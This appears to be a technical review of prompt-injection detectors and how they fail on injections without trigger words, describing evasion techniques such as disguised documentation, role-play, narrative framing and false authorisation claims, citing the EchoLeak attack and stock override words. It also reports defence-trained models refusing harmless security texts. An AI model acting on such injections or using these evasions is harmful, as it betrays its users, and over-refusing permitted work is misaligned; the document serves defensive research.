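# Prompt injections without trigger words: why detectors miss them and how to test for it

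## What injection detectors do, and what an injection without trigger words is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text gets the model to do something its user or developer did not ask for. The security nonprofit OWASP has put it first on its list of risks for such software in every edition since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how these attacks work. One defence is a detector, a program that labels text as injected or harmless before the model acts on it. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are language models with a prompt that describes what to look for.

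In a simple prompt injection, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox, and one email from a stranger contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the latest meeting notes to the stranger's address. If the assistant forwards them, the injection has worked. This injection is indirect because it arrives in content that the model reads for the user. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat box, for example to make a shop's support bot break the shop's rules. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for text from a third party, which excludes the direct case.

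Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data segments such as emails, web pages and tool output (the text that a search, inbox or database returns to an agent, meaning a model that can take actions). The model should obey s and u and treat d as material to work on. But it receives all three as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and any part of that sequence, including a sentence in an email, can influence what it does next. Special markers show where the email begins, and developers train their models to give such text no authority, but nothing in the model enforces this learned behavior. A database can keep a query apart from the value that a visitor typed into a form, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

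Injection overlaps with jailbreaking, where the attacker tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain content it would normally refuse to produce. Unlike a jailbreak, an injection needs someone else's instructions to override. Several detectors cover both, so a single score for "prompt attacks" can mostly reflect how well a detector catches jailbreaks.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

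The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, spells one out in full. The thesis concerns models that merge citizens' opinions on a policy question into one consensus statement, where a participant could submit an instruction to the model in place of an opinion. To catch these, a grammatical parser finds the main verb of each sentence and checks whether it has a subject. Seven rules then pick out imperatives:

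- a main verb with no subject
- a further verb joined to an imperative, as by "and"
- "let's" with a verb
- a verb after "please"
- "do not" with a verb
- an explicit subject such as "you" and a verb, without "should" or "must"
- a catch-all for other verb forms that tend to occur in commands

A text with more than one imperative counts as an injection.

Gudiño-Rosero illustrates the rule about joined verbs with "Stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens". "Stop" has no subject and "start" is joined to it, so the count is two and the rule classifies the sentence as an injection, even though it is an opinion addressed to a government and not an instruction to the model. The rule would also flag "Preheat the oven and grease the tin". But an order to the model with only one verb stays under the limit and passes.

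The imperative is a surface cue, meaning a feature of the wording that often accompanies attacks but does not make a text an attack. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), covers guardrails against jailbreaks. It lists low cost and ease of interpretation among the strengths of rules built on such cues, and techniques that match no known pattern as their weakness.

Most of the detectors people download are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Developers train it on many texts labeled "injected" or "harmless" until its final layer gives a score that fits the labels. Meta built the first Prompt Guard this way from mDeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters, and gave it separate classes for jailbreaks and indirect injections, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its successor, Prompt Guard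 2, comes in versions with 86 and 22 million parameters, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the training data as "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities". ProtectAI offers a similar model. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) presents another, a detector of the same name that later became PIGuard. It was trained on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 open datasets.

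Nobody writes a rule about the word "ignore" into an encoder, but the training data can put one there. Li and Liu show how to find the words in question. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of known injections and again in a collection of ordinary prompts, and took the difference

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b(w) is the rank of word w in the harmless collection and R_m(w) its rank in the malicious one. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so a large positive difference marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three reviewers with security expertise then weeded the list, which left 113 trigger words.

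An encoder that relies on such words will do well on any test that draws on the same sources. This reliance is a shortcut, because the words predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Li and Liu give the example of a harmless question about whether one can ignore a warning in one's code. The second version of ProtectAI's detector put extremely high attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. Such false alarms are called over-defense. The same shortcut should also produce the opposite error, a low score for an injection without those words.

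A prompted language model works instead from a written description of what counts as an injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes one such system, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injected instructions and remove them before the remaining text reaches the agent. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis prints the whole prompt of another, which uses GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open-weight model made for applying written policies. The prompt lists violations, such as a new instruction to amplify one viewpoint or to erase other people's opinions. It also lists exemptions, including imperative or emotional language that does not ask the model to change the consensus. The immigration sentence that the parser flags is therefore exempt. The model returns a brief rationale, a verdict of 0 or 1, and a confidence level. It flagged 99.31% of the injected texts and none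 of the genuine opinions, far better than the parser. The result is strong, but the limited variety of the material made the test easier, since the injections came from forty hand-written texts for a single task. Prompted models also cost more to run than encoders, and because they are language models reading hostile text, they may themselves be vulnerable to injection.

Known-answer detection (KAD) checks how a text affects a language model's behavior, not how the text is worded. The operator gives the model a trivial task with a known answer, typically repeating a secret code word, and appends the suspicious text. The text passes if the model returns the code word. Otherwise, something in the text has diverted the model from its task. DataSentinel refines this method by fine-tuning the checking model to be easier to divert, so that it also catches weaker or better-disguised injections.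 Chang and colleagues point out that any test of this design can miss an injection that takes effect only under a condition the test doesn't meet, such as the user asking to pay an invoice. The model may also return the code word and still do something else the injection told it to do.

The last group examines the internals of the model performing the task. TaskTracker compares the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, before and after it takes in outside text. It uses a small classifier, called a probe, trained on the shift that occurs when the model takes up a new task. Attention Tracker does something similar with attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token. Both need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. A probe still learns from labelled examples, so it can learn shortcuts too.

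### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Encoders and probes produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as injected. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The invented counts below are for a detector that scored 100 injected texts and 10,000 harmless ones.

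| Threshold | Injected texts flagged (of 100) | Harmless texts flagged (of 10,000) | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 90 | 500 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 100 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The middle row shows a TPR of 70% at 1% FPR, a measure that detector papers often report. At that FPR, 100 of the 170 alarms in the table are false, and injections are far rarer in real traffic. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at a little over 12,000 of them, about one in 100,000. On pages in that proportion, a detector with an FPR of 1% would raise roughly a thousand false alarms for every injection present. The proportion is not constant, and an inbox under deliberate attack may differ greatly from the web as a whole. Earlier work reviewed in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also concluded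 from the imbalance between benign inputs and injections that a very low FPR is a primary requirement for a detector in use.

Long documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. Prompt Guard processes up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *prompt guard* page advises developers to split longer texts and scan the segments in parallel. A 5,000-token document makes ten segments. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole document is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

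AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random injected text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two injections score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The injection scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

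AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no one would use. A detector could give its highest scores to the 2% of harmless texts that contain trigger words, score every injection just below those, and score all other harmless texts lower still. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but its TPR at 1% FPR would be zero, because any threshold low enough to catch an injection would also flag the whole 2%.

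### What an injection can leave out

The simplest version of the stranger's email, which we will call the plain command, is one imperative sentence telling the assistant what action to take. Well-known attacks also tell the assistant to disregard whatever came before, using words like "ignore" and "override".

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis propose, starts from that plain command. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They arrive at six parts, each of which defines a class:

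- the instruction itself
- the apparent source of the text
- how legible the text is to inspection
- the reason to comply
- the situation in which the model takes itself to be acting
- the form of the response

The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. Annotators label each attack from its text alone and can give it several labels. The two authors call the number six a heuristic, though none of the 1,488 categories they collected from 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class.

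An attacker can avoid the usual cues by disguising the injection as plausible documentation, such as a manual, a policy memo or a set of procedures, and including the action they want as one step among others. The text may well still contain imperatives, since manuals are full of them, but it doesn't address the model or visibly break with the surrounding text. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could extract data without a click from the victim, used this approach. Its email addressed the human recipient instead of the assistant, presented the request as routine steps, and gave compliance as the reason. Damianakis and Psounis interpret the choice of addressee as a way to get past Microsoft's classifier.

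A role-play injection gives the model a new identity or operating mode, and the action follows from that role. The text need not order the action itself, but it usually orders the model to adopt the role, so it still contains a visible instruction. A narrative injection can avoid instructions altogether by presenting the action as an event in a story or a hypothetical, without addressing anyone or using an imperative. Some stories still include an instruction, as in the PIAtlas example of a scripted scene, which ends by asking the model to carry the scene out.

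Role-play and narrative, which both belong to the situation class, may matter less than their fame suggests. Damianakis and Psounis found that class in 14% of the 4,663 benchmark templates they labelled, but in only 4% of the 4,000 they labelled from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant behind working defences. Changes to legibility, which include rewording as well as encoding, rose from 5% in the benchmarks to 69% in the competition, and appeals to a reason to comply rose from 29% to 67%. This is one competition with one kind of assistant, but it is a better guide than the benchmarks to what people try when they face a detector.

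A request phrased as a question lacks only the imperative mood. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* page gives two sample inputs. One is a stock command to ignore earlier instructions, and the other politely asks whether the model can favour a certain product in its answer. The question has a subject and a modal verb, so the parser's rules for subjectless verbs and for "you" without a modal don't match its main verb, but any reader can tell it is a request.

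A claim of authorisation states that the user has consented or that a policy allows the action. PIAtlas classifies this as the reason to comply, and its example follows the claim with a command. When the claim appears without a command, the action has to come from elsewhere, and it can come from the user's own request. If the user has asked the assistant to send a backup, an email that falsely states where backups go may be enough to misdirect it, even though the email requests nothing.

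### No trigger words, no explicit instruction, no conflict with the task

The phrase "injection without trigger words" runs together things that a tester has to keep apart.

Whether a text contains trigger words is judged against a word list or a detector's training data, so the same text can be trigger-free for one detector and not for another. The matching technique in PIAtlas is rewording, which changes how an instruction is phrased but keeps its meaning.

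A text has no explicit instruction if no passage in it openly tells the model what to do. The closest match in PIAtlas is indirect phrasing, where a statement of fact, an address to a human reader or a set of worked examples stands in for the command. PIAtlas puts 99.2% of the benchmark templates in its instruction class, but this figure can't be used to work out how many contain an explicit instruction. Damianakis and Psounis hold that every injection gives an instruction of some kind, so they put a text in that class by default if it passes no other test.

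Whether a text conflicts with the user's task depends on what the user asked for as well as on the text. The taxonomy of Chang and colleagues is the one that captures this, because it classifies an injection together with the task and the system, along nine binary dimensions. Six concern the injection and its setting: whether its source counts as trusted, whether it is split over several inputs, whether the user can see it, whether a person could understand it without decoding, whether it depends on a condition, and whether it tries to change the agent's lasting memory or settings. The other three depend on the user's task. Their example is the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below," which is content to report if the user asked for a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

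An injection can conflict with the user's task on any one of those three dimensions without the others. It can change the subject, add or alter actions, or leave the task undone. Text that gets an agent to report $50 instead of the $500 on an invoice stays on the subject and adds no action, but the user gets a wrong answer. An injection can also do none of the three. If it gets the agent to send a report to the attacker as well as to the user's supervisor, the supervisor still receives the report as requested, and the agent takes the same kind of action with one extra recipient.

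Chang and colleagues tested on a small scale whether this matters in practice. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with injections planted in the data. An undefended GPT-5.6-Luna fell for none of the original injections. They then had a model rewrite each case so that the injection was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and altered only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Because all three features changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them made the attacks succeed.

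The properties vary independently, as a few texts in the situations above show:

| Text | Trigger words? | Explicit instruction? | Conflict with the user's task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An order to disregard the user's request for a summary and forward the notes | yes | yes | yes |
| A courteous order to forward the notes, with the same request from the user | no | yes | yes |
| A remark that assistants of this kind forward the notes, same request again | no | no | yes |
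| An order to add one recipient to a report that the user is sending | no | yes | no |
| A false statement of where to send a backup that the user asked for | no | no | only in the result |
| A harmless question about ignoring a warning in one's code | yes | no | no |

A detector that flags the polite order can recognize an order without the usual trigger words. This doesn't show that it can catch the remark, which contains no order. The false address may be worded exactly like a true one.

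## Testing whether a detector reacts to single words

If a detector flags a harmless question about ignoring a compiler warning, it may have reacted to the obvious trigger word, "ignore", or to the mention of code, the phrasing, or something no person would notice. To find out whether the word was the cause, a tester has to change it and leave the rest of the text alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe such a test. They start from a harmless prompt x. One copy, x⁺ᵗ, gets a trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" at a place where the grammar allows it. Another copy, x⁺ʳ, gets a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. For a detector that reacts to trigger words, they expect

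P(flag | x⁺ᵗ) ≫ P(flag | x) ≈ P(flag | x⁺ʳ).

They also run the test backwards, by removing the trigger words from harmless prompts that contain them. A tester could combine the two like this:

1. Collect a few hundred harmless texts of the kind the detector will screen, and record its score on each.
2. Insert one trigger word into each text, and check that the result is still harmless and still makes sense.
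3. Insert a neutral word at the same place in a fresh copy.
4. Take harmless texts that contained trigger words from the start, and swap those words for neutral ones.
5. Compare the verdicts text by text, and count the changes in each direction.

The test includes a neutral word because any inserted word makes a sentence a little stranger, and a detector may react to that. Suppose it flags 4 of 200 texts untouched, 10 with the neutral word and 70 with the trigger word. Inserting a word then accounts for 6 of the 66 extra flags, and the choice of word accounts for the other 60. In step 4, swapping a word is safer than deleting it. Deleting "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning?" leaves "Can I this warning?", which a detector might flag because it is ungrammatical.

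It also helps to record the detector's scores along with its verdicts. If a text already scores 0.97, adding a trigger word can't change the verdict, however much weight the detector gives the word.

### Why training produces the fault

Li and colleagues explain the fault with a condition on the training data. Let z be the label (harmless or attack) and φ(x) a surface feature of the text, such as whether it contains "ignore". They expect a shortcut when

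I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured here in bits.

For example, in an invented training set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts, both labels are equally likely, so the label of a random text has one bit of uncertainty. If "ignore" occurs in 90 of the attacks and 2 of the harmless texts, knowing whether a text contains the word removes about 0.69 of that bit. A model that learns only this word labels 188 of the 200 texts correctly, so only the other 12 provide any incentive to learn more.

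Taken literally, the condition can't hold in a correctly labelled dataset. If intent makes a text an attack, then intent fully determines the label, and no surface feature can carry more information about it. The condition makes sense if it refers to information that the model can easily extract. That reading fits the appendix, where Li and colleagues write that training favours signals that are easy to detect and consistently predictive. A model can easily detect a word, but it has to infer intent from the whole text and sometimes from things outside it.

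*PIDS-Bench* includes a linear detector whose learned weights can be inspected. It gives each word or word pair a weight and adds the weights up. Leaving aside very common words such as "and", the terms with the highest weights for the injection class included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". Override words such as "disregard" and "directives" also occurred in 22.7% of 872 harmless prompts that the benchmark took from public collections and filtered for security-related topics. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got an injection probability of 0.85. Nobody can read the weights of a fine-tuned encoder this way, which is why the insertion test is useful.

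### What the 2026 comparison found

Li and colleagues measured how often five detectors flagged harmless prompts from two sets. The ordinary prompts come from two benchmarks, WildGuard and PINT, and the trigger set has 113 prompts with three trigger words each. Of the detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 are the encoders described earlier, Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and FMOPS and Deepset are small open encoders trained on the same public injection dataset.

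| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Trigger set flagged | Trigger set flagged after removal of the trigger words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns show the effect of removing trigger words from the same prompts, while the first two compare different prompts. Lakera Guard's jump of 49.4 percentage points between the first two columns makes it look like the most word-driven of the five detectors, but removing the trigger words lowers its rate by only 10.8 points. The other 38.6 points must come from something else about the prompts or the measurement. For ProtectAI v2, removing the words eliminates most of the jump, 30.1 of 40.1 points.

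For Prompt Guard 2, the first comparison instead understates the effect of the trigger words. Its false-alarm rate is 4.1 points higher on the prompts with trigger words than on ordinary prompts, but removing the words lowers the rate by 9.8 points, to well below its rate on ordinary prompts. Apart from the trigger words, this set is therefore easier for Prompt Guard 2 than the ordinary one. It flagged about 13 of the 113 prompts with the words and 2 without them, so most of its false alarms on this set depended on the words. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 61 with the words and 27 without them.

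The number of prompts Deepset flags barely changes, from about 99 to 98. Flag rates alone can't show whether it reacts to trigger words. It also flags two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, and if its scores on the 113 prompts are far above the threshold, removing a word could lower them considerably without changing a verdict.

The baseline depends on which ordinary prompts are used. Li and Liu (2024) found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 24.8% of the harmless WildGuard prompts and 2.8% of the harmless PINT prompts. The average of these rates, 13.8%, is the baseline in the table. If the baseline came from WildGuard alone, ProtectAI's rate after removal (23.8%) would look ordinary.

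Four of the five baselines, all but Prompt Guard 2's, match the 2024 figures to within a tenth of a point, so Li and colleagues probably reused them. This matters most for Lakera Guard, which flagged 20.4% of the same 113 prompts in Li and Liu's test and 58.5% in the later paper. Lakera can change its service or its threshold at any time, so an old baseline and a new trigger-set rate may come from different versions of the product. The removal comparison avoids this problem as long as both runs used the same version.

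Li and colleagues define the neutral-word control and state three times that matched neutral words did not raise refusal rates, but they give no figures for it in the paper or its appendix. Those figures would have been the best evidence. The main comparison also did not measure single insertions. In their abstract, Li and colleagues attribute an increase of up to 50% to one inserted trigger word, but the trigger set consists of prompts written around three trigger words. The 50% seems to be Lakera's increase of 49.4 points, most of which did not come from the trigger words.

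The removal results show that trigger words alone cause many of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's. They don't show how much a single word contributes, and the effect of a neutral word is still unknown.

### Words are one shortcut among several

The same paper tests language models fine-tuned to resist injected instructions with methods such as StruQ and SecAlign. This defence training often, but not always, makes a model more likely to mistake the trigger set's harmless prompts for injections. When asked to classify the set, Llama 3 labelled 7.1% of the harmless prompts as injections without defence training, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. For Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, but SecAlign lowered it to zero.

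Position had a larger effect. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and asked for answers to both. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the questions placed first and 89.6% of those placed second. Undefended Mistral failed to answer 2.7% and 2.3%. The Llama 3 results are harder to interpret because the second question was in a separate field that these defences teach the model to treat as data, so not answering it is partly what the training was for. The Mistral prompt had no such field, so position is a better explanation for its results.

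A tester who always inserts the trigger word at the end of a text could therefore be measuring the effect of its position as well as the effect of the word itself. The tester can separate the two by varying the position and putting the neutral word in the same position as the trigger word each time.

*False Sense of Security* (2026) reports that malicious-input probes also rely on trigger words, along with instructional patterns, and attributes their poor results on new data to this reliance. Simple methods that count short word sequences did about as well as the probes.

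### The NotInject set

The 113 prompts come from NotInject, the dataset that Li and Liu built in 2024 to measure over-defense. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote harmless sentences that had to contain one, two or three words from their list of 113 trigger words. It wrote 113 sentences for each number of trigger words. A language model then screened all 339 sentences for anything that might work as an injection, and people reviewed all of them. The topics range from everyday questions and programming to fiction, and some sentences are in other languages, such as Chinese and Russian.

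NotInject has no matching versions of its sentences without the trigger words, because the model wrote each sentence around them. A high flag rate on it could therefore come from the trigger words or from anything else the sentences share. The removal step by Li and colleagues produces the matching versions, but it leaves some sentences broken.

The three parts differ in topic as well as in the number of trigger words. From the one-word prompts to the three-word prompts, everyday questions fall from 58 to 19 and technical questions rise from 16 to 41. ProtectAI v2 flagged 23.9%, 52.2% and 54.0% of the three parts in 2024, and some of that increase may have come from the technical subject matter.

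The other 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. The first Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of the prompts in NotInject, Deepset flagged 94.7% and FMOPS flagged 94.4%. Trigger words hardly mattered, since these detectors also flagged most ordinary harmless prompts. Meta's second version of Prompt Guard is much better, flagging 11.5% of the NotInject prompts with three trigger words, where the first version flagged all of them.

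Newer classifiers do better still. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often several general safety classifiers flagged NotInject's harmless prompts. As the number of trigger words rose from one to three, Granite's rate went from 1.8% to 10.6% and Qwen3Guard's from 0% to 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing. NotInject is close to solved for models of this kind. However, they look for unsafe content in general, so they may never have learned to associate words like "ignore" with attacks and may have no such bias to correct.

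### Retraining against trigger words

Li and Liu also proposed a remedy, which they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, published it under the detector's present name. It works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder on the collected injections and harmless texts in the usual way.
2. Feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an injection, so each one that it labels an attack reveals a bias.
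3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of one, two or three of those tokens, and use a language model to weed out any that are not harmless.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train the encoder again from scratch.

The second step doesn't need a list of suspicious words because it finds the words the detector reacts to. It can miss combinations, though, since a detector may pass "previous" and "instructions" separately and still react to the pair.

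Retraining the detector from scratch with the new texts lowered the false-alarm rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and slightly raised the share of attacks caught, from 76.0% to 77.4%. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing model on the new texts, the false-alarm rate fell only to 31.9%. For comparison, they also tried a general method for removing shortcuts, which reduced false alarms about as much as their own method but caught only 65.5% of attacks.

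"For free" holds only at the chosen dose:

| Harmless texts generated | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Adding more harmless examples reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average, apparently on the same benchmarks they report, so their headline figures are probably slightly too high.

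A more serious doubt is that the harmless texts added to PIGuard's training data resemble the test. PIGuard was not trained on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of harmless texts, using the same prompt and the same scheme of one, two or three suspicious words. PIGuard may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o-mini works such words into a sentence.

*PIDS-Bench* offers the best evidence on this. It adds 419 harmless texts that resemble injections to the training data of a DeBERTa encoder, the same family as PIGuard. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the benchmark's own harmless prompts, which resemble the added texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. With DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, the rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, though the difference was not significant over five training runs. Varying the number of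 added texts between 100 and 419 had no systematic effect on false alarms on the public prompts. Adding texts that resemble the public prompts might work better, but the benchmark does not test that.

The detectors in *PIDS-Bench* also reacted to more than vocabulary. Among the outside prompts, DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those with an instruction-like construction, such as asking the model to act as someone, compared with 24.7% of the rest. A remedy aimed only at words doesn't address this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs from the agent benchmark AgentDojo.

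### Trigger words in a particular application

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) puts the NotInject words into prompts for six applications: shopping, Covid questions, films, shares, travel and Python programming. Each harmless test prompt begins with a request typical of the application, continues with a linking phrase that contains trigger words, and ends with a second harmless request. The attacks have the same structure, but the final request is malicious and the linking phrase avoids the best-known trigger words. The opening request is ordinary in both sets, so a detector can't use it to tell them apart.

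ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 27.1% of harmless prompts in the Python setting and 82.3% in the travel setting, the lowest and highest rates, so a single over-defense score can hide large differences between applications. Its miss rate varied less, from 15.0% to 30.6%. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, flagged between 2.6% and 13.2% of the harmless prompts, but it also wrote the prompts, which may have helped it.

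The figures for PIGuard, still called InjecGuard there, and for FMOPS are not safe to use because both look reversed. In five of the six applications, PIGuard appears to raise false alarms on more than 98% of harmless prompts and to miss more than 98% of attacks. Swapping its two labels would make those results nearly perfect, so a mix-up in reading its output seems the most likely explanation. FMOPS flags nothing, whereas Li and Liu found that it flagged almost everything.

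Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detector, CaptureGuard, in separate versions for films, shares and Python, adding examples from each application to PIGuard's open training sources. It missed at most 0.15% of the attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts. These test prompts were made by the same procedure as the training prompts, so the near-perfect scores resemble the *PIDS-Bench* result on specially written text. Outside its applications, CaptureGuard did worse than PIGuard. It wrongly flagged 21.0% of NotInject, compared with 12.7% for PIGuard, and caught 54.8% of the indirect injections in the BIPIA benchmark, compared with 68.3%.

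*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applied a related remedy to probes on six open models. The probes classify what an agent has just read in AgentDojo. For each attack in the training data, Kale and Vishwanath added two harmless counterparts, a clean twin and a look-alike. The clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. The look-alike keeps the attack's formatted block but puts a harmless notice inside it. In applications that the probes had trained on, the median false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on clean twins and from 98% to 11% on look-alikes.

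They also added each counterpart on its own. With only twins added, the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. With only look-alikes added, they flagged 12% of look-alikes and 37% of twins. Each addition mostly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove. False alarms also fell from 90% to 33% on harmless instructions to human readers, which no probe had seen in training. That is more transfer than *PIDS-Bench* found, though all these cases were planted in the same simulated tasks.

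### What false alarms say about missed attacks

Over-defense does not prove that a detector will miss injections without trigger words. Suppose a detector's score is b for a trigger word plus m for everything else in the text, and it flags any text that scores above 0.5. If b is 0.6, a harmless text with m = 0.1 scores 0.1 without the word and 0.7 with it, so adding the word gets the text flagged. This insertion test measures b, but whether the detector catches an injection without trigger words depends on that injection's m. That could be 0.8 or 0.2, and no test on harmless text can determine which.

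In published scores, detectors that raise many false alarms don't reliably miss many attacks, and a low false-alarm rate may only mean that a detector seldom flags anything. The first Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of NotInject in 2024, but it also caught 97.1% of the attacks that Li and Liu tried. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged 0.3% of NotInject and caught 28.3% of the attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Prompt Guard 2 raised false alarms on 15.2% of the difficult harmless prompts, far fewer than the encoders trained for the benchmark, but caught only 36.9% of injections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 gives scores close to zero to injections with harmless wording.

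Training a model to resist injections sometimes increases both false alarms and missed attacks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models with StruQ or SecAlign training on 61 harmless technical texts that use security vocabulary, such as instructions for overriding a timeout setting. These models refused between 25% and 71% of the texts, while the undefended versions refused none. Of 289 attacks designed to avoid keywords, undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. Reliance on trigger words would produce this pattern. But some of the attacks are closer to jailbreaks, and a model that ignored an injected instruction without refusing would count as having missed it. With Mistral, StruQ instead slightly increased refusals of attacks.

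An insertion test shows that a word can change the detector's verdict even when the meaning stays harmless. This is a good reason to suspect that the detector also relies on that word to catch real attacks, and to test it on attacks that lack the word.

A detector can stop raising false alarms on "ignore" and still rely on the word. In the invented training set of 200 texts, adding 90 harmless texts that contain "ignore" would make its presence nearly useless for spotting attacks, since 90 attacks and 92 harmless texts would then contain it. Its absence would still point strongly to "harmless", because only 10 of the 108 texts without it are attacks. To correct that, the training data needs more attacks without the word.

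Retraining can make a detector miss more attacks at a fixed threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their retrained probes on applications outside the training data, the probes flagged only 10% of look-alikes, compared with 94% for the standard probes. They also flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text without the formatted block, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

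## Testing whether a detector misses injections that contain no explicit instruction

An attack without trigger words usually still contains an explicit instruction, such as the polite request to forward the meeting notes, and a detector can catch the attack by recognising that instruction. To learn whether a detector depends on explicit instructions, a tester needs attacks that contain none.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 991 malicious texts by whether they contain an explicit instruction. The texts come from attacks on web agents, which browse and click on a user's behalf. PromptArmor, the best single detector, caught 274 of the 601 texts with explicit instructions and none of the 390 without. The two groups also differ in several other ways, so the missing instructions may explain only part of this gap.

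### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

Two people should label the texts independently, because the boundary is less obvious than it sounds. A question, a form label and a policy stated as a rule can all tell a reader what to do. Liu and colleagues counted a text as containing an explicit instruction only when both annotators agreed that it did, so any disputed texts went into the group without instructions. If a detector finds borderline texts easier to catch, this makes the gap look smaller than it is. It would be cleaner to set disputed texts aside and report how far the labellers agreed beyond chance:

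κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts they agreed on and p_e the share they would agree on by luck. If each labeller calls half of 200 texts explicit, luck alone gives 50% agreement, so agreement on 180 texts gives κ = 0.8.

Each injection that contains an instruction then needs a counterpart that aims at the same result without one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Beyond Instruction Override*, with 90 cases set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Within each case, they vary only the planted text and keep its location, the user's task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same. In one case, the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99 and a dishonest buyer wants $1,074.99. In the evidence submitted, the buyer can ask for the higher sum, misstate the refund policy or misstate the amount authorised,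 and the seller would lose the same amount each way.

The rewritten text also has to work on an agent. If no agent acts on it, it is no longer an attack, and a detector that lets it through does the user no harm. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check that each text justified the harmful outcome by itself, which eliminated 101 of 1,491 texts. Another 47 failed a check on what they targeted. The researchers then tested the remaining 1,343 on real agents, with and without defences.

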